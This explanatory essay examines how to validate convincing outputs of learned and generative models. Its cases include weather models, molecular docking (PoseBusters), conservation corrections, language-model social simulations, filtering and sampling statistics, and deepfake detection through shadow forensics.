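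Small errors also tend to grow incorrectly in learned weather models. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast (the butterfly effect). Selz and Craig's 2023 paper *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* found that a learned model completely failed to reproduce this. Differences grew so slowly in the model that, according to the University of Munich, it would greatly overestimate how predictable the weather is.

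*Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) then tested more models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth, and in the others that growth came only from numerical noise. Chen and colleagues found more realistic growth at large scales in the newer ensembles. Their test could show little about small scales in the three entirely learned models, because the forecasts there already differed as much as possible at the first step.

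### Record heat

A model that learned from past weather may fail when the weather breaks a record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in April that HRES, a physics-based model, did better than learned models on such events. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

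Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reported the opposite for two learned ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen. They counted a temperature in 2022 as a record if it exceeded every temperature from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's misses to a similar level, but its probabilities were still less accurate than those of the learned models.

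Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score forecasts. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models that each give a single forecast. Zhang also led the April study. HRES tended to do best when they counted only the records that occurred, but on that test a forecaster who predicted a record every day would also do well at avoiding misses. When the measure included false alarms, the learned models generally did better. They predicted too few extremes, while HRES raised more false alarms. The measure that includes false alarms is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size.

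The results also depend on the reference data. ECMWF's own analysis of 2022 contains 795,818 local heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis for their main results, and got mixed results with ERA5. The learned models did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin, and WeatherNext2 was 10% better on records three days ahead.

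On balance, the evidence favours learned ensembles for ordinary heat records, but it covers only one variable in one year. Predicting a local record also doesn't necessarily require a model to go outside its training data, because a temperature that London has never reached may be common in Madrid.

A model can forecast well and still be physically inconsistent. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. Yet FuXi's wind and pressure are badly inconsistent with each other by day ten. Such a model may be the right choice for forecasting dangerous heat, but calculating rising air from its winds requires the winds to be consistent with each other. For this reason, Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather was not a general-purpose simulator of the atmosphere.

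### Molecules in almost the right place

Docking programs predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits into a protein. Researchers usually judge a prediction by its root-mean-square distance from the true structure,

$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the predicted and true positions of atom $i$. A common standard for success is 2 ångströms (Å) or less. A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, so this leaves room for serious mistakes.

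Many molecules have a handedness. Swapping two of the four groups around a carbon atom can turn such a molecule into a different one, as a left glove differs from a right. Suppose a program places 23 of a molecule's 25 atoms perfectly but swaps two single-atom groups, moving each by 2.5 Å. The RMSD is $\sqrt{2\times2.5^2/25}$, or about 0.7 Å. The prediction easily passes the RMSD test, although it shows the wrong molecule.

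*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) therefore added checks of chemistry and geometry. Each bond length must lie within 25% of its expected range, rings that should be flat must be nearly flat, and the handedness must match that of the true molecule. To rule out clashes, the distance between a drug atom and a protein atom must be more than 75% of the sum of their radii. The limits are loose enough that nearly all the real structures pass.

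They first tested the programs on 85 well-known pairs of proteins and molecules. The table shows results for five of the seven programs.

| Program | Kind | Within 2 Å (%) | Within 2 Å and valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Conventional | 67 | 64 |
| AutoDock Vina | Conventional | 58 | 56 |
| DiffDock | Learned | 72 | 47 |
| Uni-Mol | Learned | 45 | 12 |
| TankBind | Learned | 59 | 5.9 |

DiffDock, a diffusion model, ranked first when predictions were judged only by distance, but third when they also had to be valid. TankBind often got the handedness wrong, and Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong. The conventional programs lost little because they turn a molecule only around bonds that can rotate and penalise clashes during the search. On 308 newer pairs that none of the learned programs had trained on, DiffDock's share of close and valid predictions fell to 12%, compared with 55% for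 Gold and 58% for Vina.

These figures describe an early generation of learned docking programs, so we can't use them to estimate how often current ones fail. But RMSD misses the same kinds of errors whichever program it is used to judge.

Buttenschoen and colleagues repaired many of the predictions by moving the atoms to reduce a calculated energy, which rises steeply when bonds stretch or atoms overlap. Even after these repairs, the best learned program performed worse than the conventional ones. Small adjustments can fix a stretched bond, but they would not normally correct a molecule's handedness, because that requires moving groups of atoms past each other.

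### Restoring a total without restoring the pattern

Developers can also impose physical laws, such as conservation of mass, by penalising violations during training. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) describes a training constraint that kept forecast winds closer to geostrophic balance. A penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. NeuralGCM instead builds equations into the model itself, which helps explain its small drift, but Kasteleyn and colleagues report that it costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

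Another option, which takes less computation, is to correct the output. Suppose four neighbouring boxes of air each hold 10 units of water, and no water can enter or leave the group. The wind moves 4 units from the first box to the second. A generator removes those 4 units from the first box but does not add them to the second.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
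| Truth | 6 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Generated | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Corrected | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 40 |

The smallest correction, measured by squared change, divides the missing 4 units equally. With $n$ boxes and a required total of $M$, the corrected amounts are

$$x_i'=x_i+\frac{M-\sum_j x_j}{n}.$$

The total is now right, but the second box is still 3 units short and every other box has one unit too many. The sum of squared errors falls from 16 to 12. This correction can never increase that sum, because the true row also has the required total. But the sum of absolute errors rises from 4 to 6, and three boxes that were correct are now wrong. The corrected row would still pass a check of total mass that the generated row would fail.

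A diffusion model can apply the same correction to its estimate at every denoising step, so later steps can adjust the pattern. The result may be more plausible, but the total still contains no information about which box the water belongs in.

A stricter method has the model predict the flow across each boundary between boxes. Whatever leaves one box then enters its neighbour, so the model cannot lose water in transit. If it correctly predicts that 4 units flow from box 1 to box 2, it gets the true row. If it instead predicts that the 4 units flow from box 2 to box 3, the boxes contain 10, 6, 14 and 10. That forecast conserves water in every box and at every boundary, but it moves water between the wrong boxes.

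## What checks justify trusting a convincing output?

Whether an output is good enough depends on what it is for. A weather model whose winds contradict its air pressure may still be the best choice for forecasting a heatwave. Engineers who build simulators held this view long before generative AI. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, calls a model valid only if it is accurate enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Sargent recommends setting the required accuracy before building the model, or very soon after starting. Someone who sets it after seeing convincing results may be tempted to choose a standard that those results already meet.

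### Looking right, obeying rules and matching reality

Looking right, obeying the stated rules and matching reality are separate properties, but a polished output can make them seem like one. Sargent's list of validation techniques includes ways to test for each. A city that simulates its fire service to decide where to build a new station, for example, could use them to check its simulation for all three.

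In a test of face validity, people who know the system judge whether the model's behaviour is reasonable. For example, an experienced fire chief might watch an animation of a simulated day and see nothing odd. A test of "data relationship correctness" checks whether the numbers satisfy known relationships, such as that the fire engines at the stations and those out on calls add up to the number the city owns. The city can also compare the simulation with measurements, such as the number of fires last year and the time engines took to reach them.

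If simulated engines take six minutes on average to arrive and real ones take nine, the chief might not notice, and the simulation would still account for every engine. Only comparing the simulation with measurements would reveal the error, which could put the station in the wrong place. Sargent writes that high confidence usually requires such comparisons under several sets of conditions. If nobody can collect data on the real system, experts can still judge the output and researchers can compare it with other models, but they usually can't reach very high confidence.

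Researchers who simulate societies with language models often judge the results only by how plausible they look. In these simulations, a language model plays each person, usually with a description of a personality and a memory of past events, and the simulated people interact. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such studies. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgement, such as ratings of how believable the behaviour was or a loose comparison with well-known social patterns. In 22, subjective judgement was the only main form of validation. The expert judges were often the researchers themselves, although Sargent thinks a model's users or an independent team should usually decide whether it is valid.

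One of the reviewed studies shows why it helps to measure the size of an effect as well as check that it appears. The study simulated the discussion site Reddit to look for the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike of a comment leads others to follow. The effect appeared, but it was stronger among the simulated users than among people. A check for the effect's presence alone would have missed this difference, and anyone who used the simulation to estimate how much damage fake votes could do would probably have got too high a figure.

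The review can't show that fluent dialogue caused researchers to check less. Social scientists had also criticised older simulations, in which people followed simple if-then rules, for poor validation. But those simulations looked crude, which gave readers a reason to doubt them. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that researchers must go beyond plausible interaction and show that the agents, mechanisms and overall results correspond to whatever the simulation represents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) builds on Sargent's framework and adds coherence checks designed for language-model agents.

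### What four uses require

Some rules matter a great deal for one use and hardly at all for another.

| Use | Rules that matter | Cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration for a story | Those that readers would notice, or that the picture is meant to explain | Usually embarrassment |
| Test data for a shop's software | Formats, totals, the order of dates, and anything else the software checks | Hours spent on bugs that don't exist |
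| Training data for a medical model | Anatomy, diagnosis codes and units | Possibly nothing, possibly the same wrong advice to many patients |
| Evidence that an event happened | Optics, mechanics, and the facts of the time and place | A wrong verdict, if nobody notices |

Plausibility is enough for most illustrations. A wrong shadow in a picture for a short story doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. But an illustration of the arteries of the hand for surgical students has to be accurate, because its purpose is to show how the parts connect. The same generated picture of cells may be harmless on a journal's cover, but in the results section it implies that somebody saw those cells through a microscope. Li (2026), in *AI images are more convincing than ever*, warns that convincing generated images are getting into scientific journals and undermining trust in science.

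Software testers need some impossible rows. To check whether a shop's program rejects orders delivered before they were placed, testers have to give it such an order. Impossible rows do harm when testers believe they are valid, because the program's correct rejection then looks like a bug. Realistic proportions matter less. A good test set includes a customer born on 29 February, even though only about one person in 1,461 is, because a program might fail on that date.

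In medical training data, how often each condition appears can matter more than whether every record is possible. Suppose half the synthetic patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, when the true share in the clinic is far lower. A model trained on them would exaggerate the risk even if every record were possible. Conversely, Stoian and colleagues found that tables full of impossible rows could train predictors about as well as the repaired versions did. Counting impossible records therefore isn't enough to show whether the data are good enough. A more direct test is to train the model and measure its errors on real patients whose records weren't used to train it or to make the synthetic data. Those patients should include enough people from each group the model will serve, because a good average can hide bad results for a small group.

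An impossible shadow is usually a flaw in a generated image, but when a faked photograph is presented as evidence, the shadow is useful because it can expose the fake. A fake that shows something entirely possible, such as a handshake between two presidents who never met, is more dangerous.

Some researchers defend plausibility as a sufficient standard for early work, and *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts that a merely believable simulation may be adequate for brainstorming and prototyping. But it objects to using such a simulation to explore unknown scenarios. For a simulation to predict what would happen under a new policy, its simulated people have to respond for roughly the right reasons, and believable conversation is weak evidence that they do.

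The cost of checking also supports the case for accepting plausible outputs. According to Sargent, each increase in confidence usually costs more than the last and is worth less to the user. It makes sense to stop checking when the next check would cost more than it is worth, so a picture for a birthday card may not need any checks.

### What filtering buys

When a program can test the rules, the simplest remedy is to discard every output that fails. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. A constraint layer changes invalid rows, but rejection sampling leaves each output as it is and only decides whether to keep it. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces output $x$, and $q(V)$ the total probability it gives to the valid set $V$. The outputs that pass then have the distribution

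$$q(x\mid V)=\frac{q(x)}{q(V)}\quad\text{for } x \text{ in } V,$$

and probability zero everywhere else. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q(V)$, so a valid output takes $1/q(V)$ attempts on average. If 5% of outputs are valid, that is 20 attempts. For the worst of the synthetic intensive-care tables, where only about 0.1% of rows were valid, it would be 1,000.

The formula divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so filtering can't correct the proportions among them. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women, and a generator produces 1,000 records of men and 1,000 of women. If 10% of the men's records and 50% of the women's break a rule, the filter keeps 900 men and 500 women. Every remaining record obeys the rules, but only 36% are of women. The generator was already producing too few valid records of women, but the invalid ones brought the total up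 to half. Something similar may explain why discarding invalid rows usually made predictors worse in Stoian and Giunchiglia's tests.

The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are valid, and a checker accepts all the valid ones and rejects 98% of the others. It still accepts 190 of the 9,500 invalid outputs, so about 28% of what it keeps is impossible. Automated judges of pictures and video are far less accurate than that. Training the generator to satisfy the checker can make the problem worse, because it also rewards violations that the checker misses.

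### How many clean outputs are enough

Someone who can't check every output can check a random sample. If the true violation rate is $v$, the chance that $n$ independent checks find no violation is

$$(1-v)^n.$$

If 1% of a model's outputs violate a constraint, the probability of finding no violations in 300 independent checks is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 checks therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 1%. For $n$ checks without a violation, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such checks.

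Sargent calls the probability of accepting an invalid model the "model user's risk", and writes that it must be kept small. Suppose a hospital needs a violation rate below 1%, and a generator's true rate is exactly 1%. A test that accepts the generator after 300 outputs without a violation will wrongly accept it 5% of the time, and a test that requires only 50 will do so about 60% of the time. Someone who adopts a generator after looking through a few dozen good examples takes a similar risk, and a larger one if the developer chose the examples.

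These figures hold only if the sample comes from the same conditions as the eventual use. No number of checks on ordinary rides would have revealed how badly the taxi model trained on shortest routes handled detours. Sargent notes that a model can be accurate under many conditions and still be invalid elsewhere within its intended range of use. The figures also depend on the checker's accuracy. If it misses half of all violations, finding none in a sample of 300 still allows a true violation rate of about 2%.

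Building a rule into the generator removes the need to check sampled outputs for violations of that rule, provided the program works as intended. The outputs can still break other rules. For example, a generator that always puts the delivery date after the order date can still produce an order for a negative number of mugs.

### When a rule rejects real cases

Strict rules can also remove possible cases. If a hospital discarded every synthetic record of an adult shorter than 120 cm, it would remove many errors but also some realistic records of adults with dwarfism. A model trained on the remaining records could calculate a dangerous dose for a patient with dwarfism.

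For real data, Sargent advises investigating every outlier. If an outlier turns out to be correct, the modeller should build the reason for it into the model. A hospital can investigate an outlier in a real record by measuring the patient again, but a synthetic record has no patient to measure. The only checks left are whether such a person could exist and whether the other columns fit, for example whether the weight is reasonable for that height.

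It helps to separate definite rules from warnings. A program can safely reject a total that differs from the sum of its parts by more than rounding allows. An unusual height is only a warning, so it should go to someone with medical knowledge, or stay in the data if such heights appear about as often as in real records. This takes more work than a single filter, and the work would be wasted on a table that only has to fill a demonstration screen.

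### Impossibility as evidence of a fake

Courts and newsrooms usually receive a picture without the generator that may have made it, so they can't measure the generator's violation rate. They can still look for something impossible in the picture itself. Farid's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* explains how to do this with shadows.

The test uses the same straight-line rule as the pictures of a sun, a pole and its shadow. Apart from lens distortion, a camera records straight lines as straight lines, so the rule also holds within a photograph. An examiner draws a line from the tip of a post's shadow through the top of the post, and does the same for other objects. If there is one light, all the lines must meet at a single point. Two lines will almost always meet, so the test needs at least three. The same test works for reflections in a flat mirror, using lines that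 connect each point to its reflection.

The examiner has to match the points correctly, which is easy for the corner of a box and hard for a round bush. If the lines are nearly parallel, a tiny error in placing them moves their meeting point a long way. A clear failure even after allowing for these problems is strong evidence that the picture is not an unaltered photograph.

A clean result proves much less than a detected flaw. In *I've studied deepfakes for more than 25 years* (June 2026), an essay based on a conversation with Farid, he explains that finding one thing wrong more or less settles that something is fake, but if you run test after test and find nothing, "It means you didn't find anything."

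Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the quality of the fakes. Suppose half the pictures that reach an examiner are real, the tests never flag a real picture, and they find a flaw in a share $d$ of the fakes. A picture without a detectable flaw is then real with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,(1-d)}=\frac{1}{2-d}.$$

If half the items an examiner sees are fake, and real items never show flaws, the value of finding no flaws depends on how often fakes show them. When 80% of fakes show flaws, an item without any has an 83% chance of being real. If generators improve until only 10% of fakes show flaws, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

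The assumption of no false alarms matters more as fakes improve. Suppose the tests also wrongly flag 5% of real pictures, another invented figure. A flagged picture then has a 94% chance of being fake if 80% of fakes show flaws, but only a 67% chance if 10% do. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says the hardest part of detection is keeping false alarms low, and compares a system that raises too many to car alarms that everyone ignores. In court, he points to the specific flaw instead of reporting a computer's result. That should also help the other side challenge a mistake, since another expert can redraw the lines.

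Telltale signs of AI images, such as distorted fingers, have largely disappeared, according to an AI expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*, from July 2026. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that Americans recognise pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Farid reports similar results in GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*. People did no better than chance with photographs, were right about 65% of the time with voices, and did a little better with video, but he sees accuracy on all three heading towards chance.

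Training may slow this decline. In an Australian study from June 2026, teaching people to look for six features of generated faces nearly doubled their accuracy (Macdonald, 2026, *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*). *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some participants came close to perfect. But the study covered only faces, and developers may remove those six features too.

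Experts have trouble as well. Writing about shadows in the days of the generator DALL·E 2, Farid thought it might be only a matter of time before generators got perspective right. Schaper's *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos* reports that he has since noticed dramatic improvements in shadows and in the paths of moving objects. He has begun to fail his own tests, according to a New York Times profile summarised in PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026).

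Those reports are consistent with Farid's continued confidence in forensic analysis, because judging by eye is different from measuring. In the June essay, he maintains that generated scenes still get the physics subtly wrong and that computational tools can detect these errors. He co-founded a company that sells such tools, so he has an interest in the claim, but the measured errors in the lamp experiment and in generated video also support it. An analysis takes about an hour on average, and a fake may gain millions of views in that time.

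Examiners also have tests that don't depend on the scene. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes how Farid's team checks whether the faint noise in a picture matches what a real camera produces. A generated picture of a possible street could still fail this test. In the calculation above, adding tests raises $d$, which makes a clean result more informative, but each new test can also add false alarms.

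Proving that a camera recorded a video doesn't establish which event it shows. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* recounts a dispute over a Tomahawk missile that struck an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. President Trump initially suggested that another country might have fired it, and Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American. A genuine recording of a different strike would pass tests of shadows and camera noise. To connect a video to an event, investigators have to compare it with independent evidence, such as satellite pictures of the buildings, the weather that day, other people's recordings and fragments of the missile.
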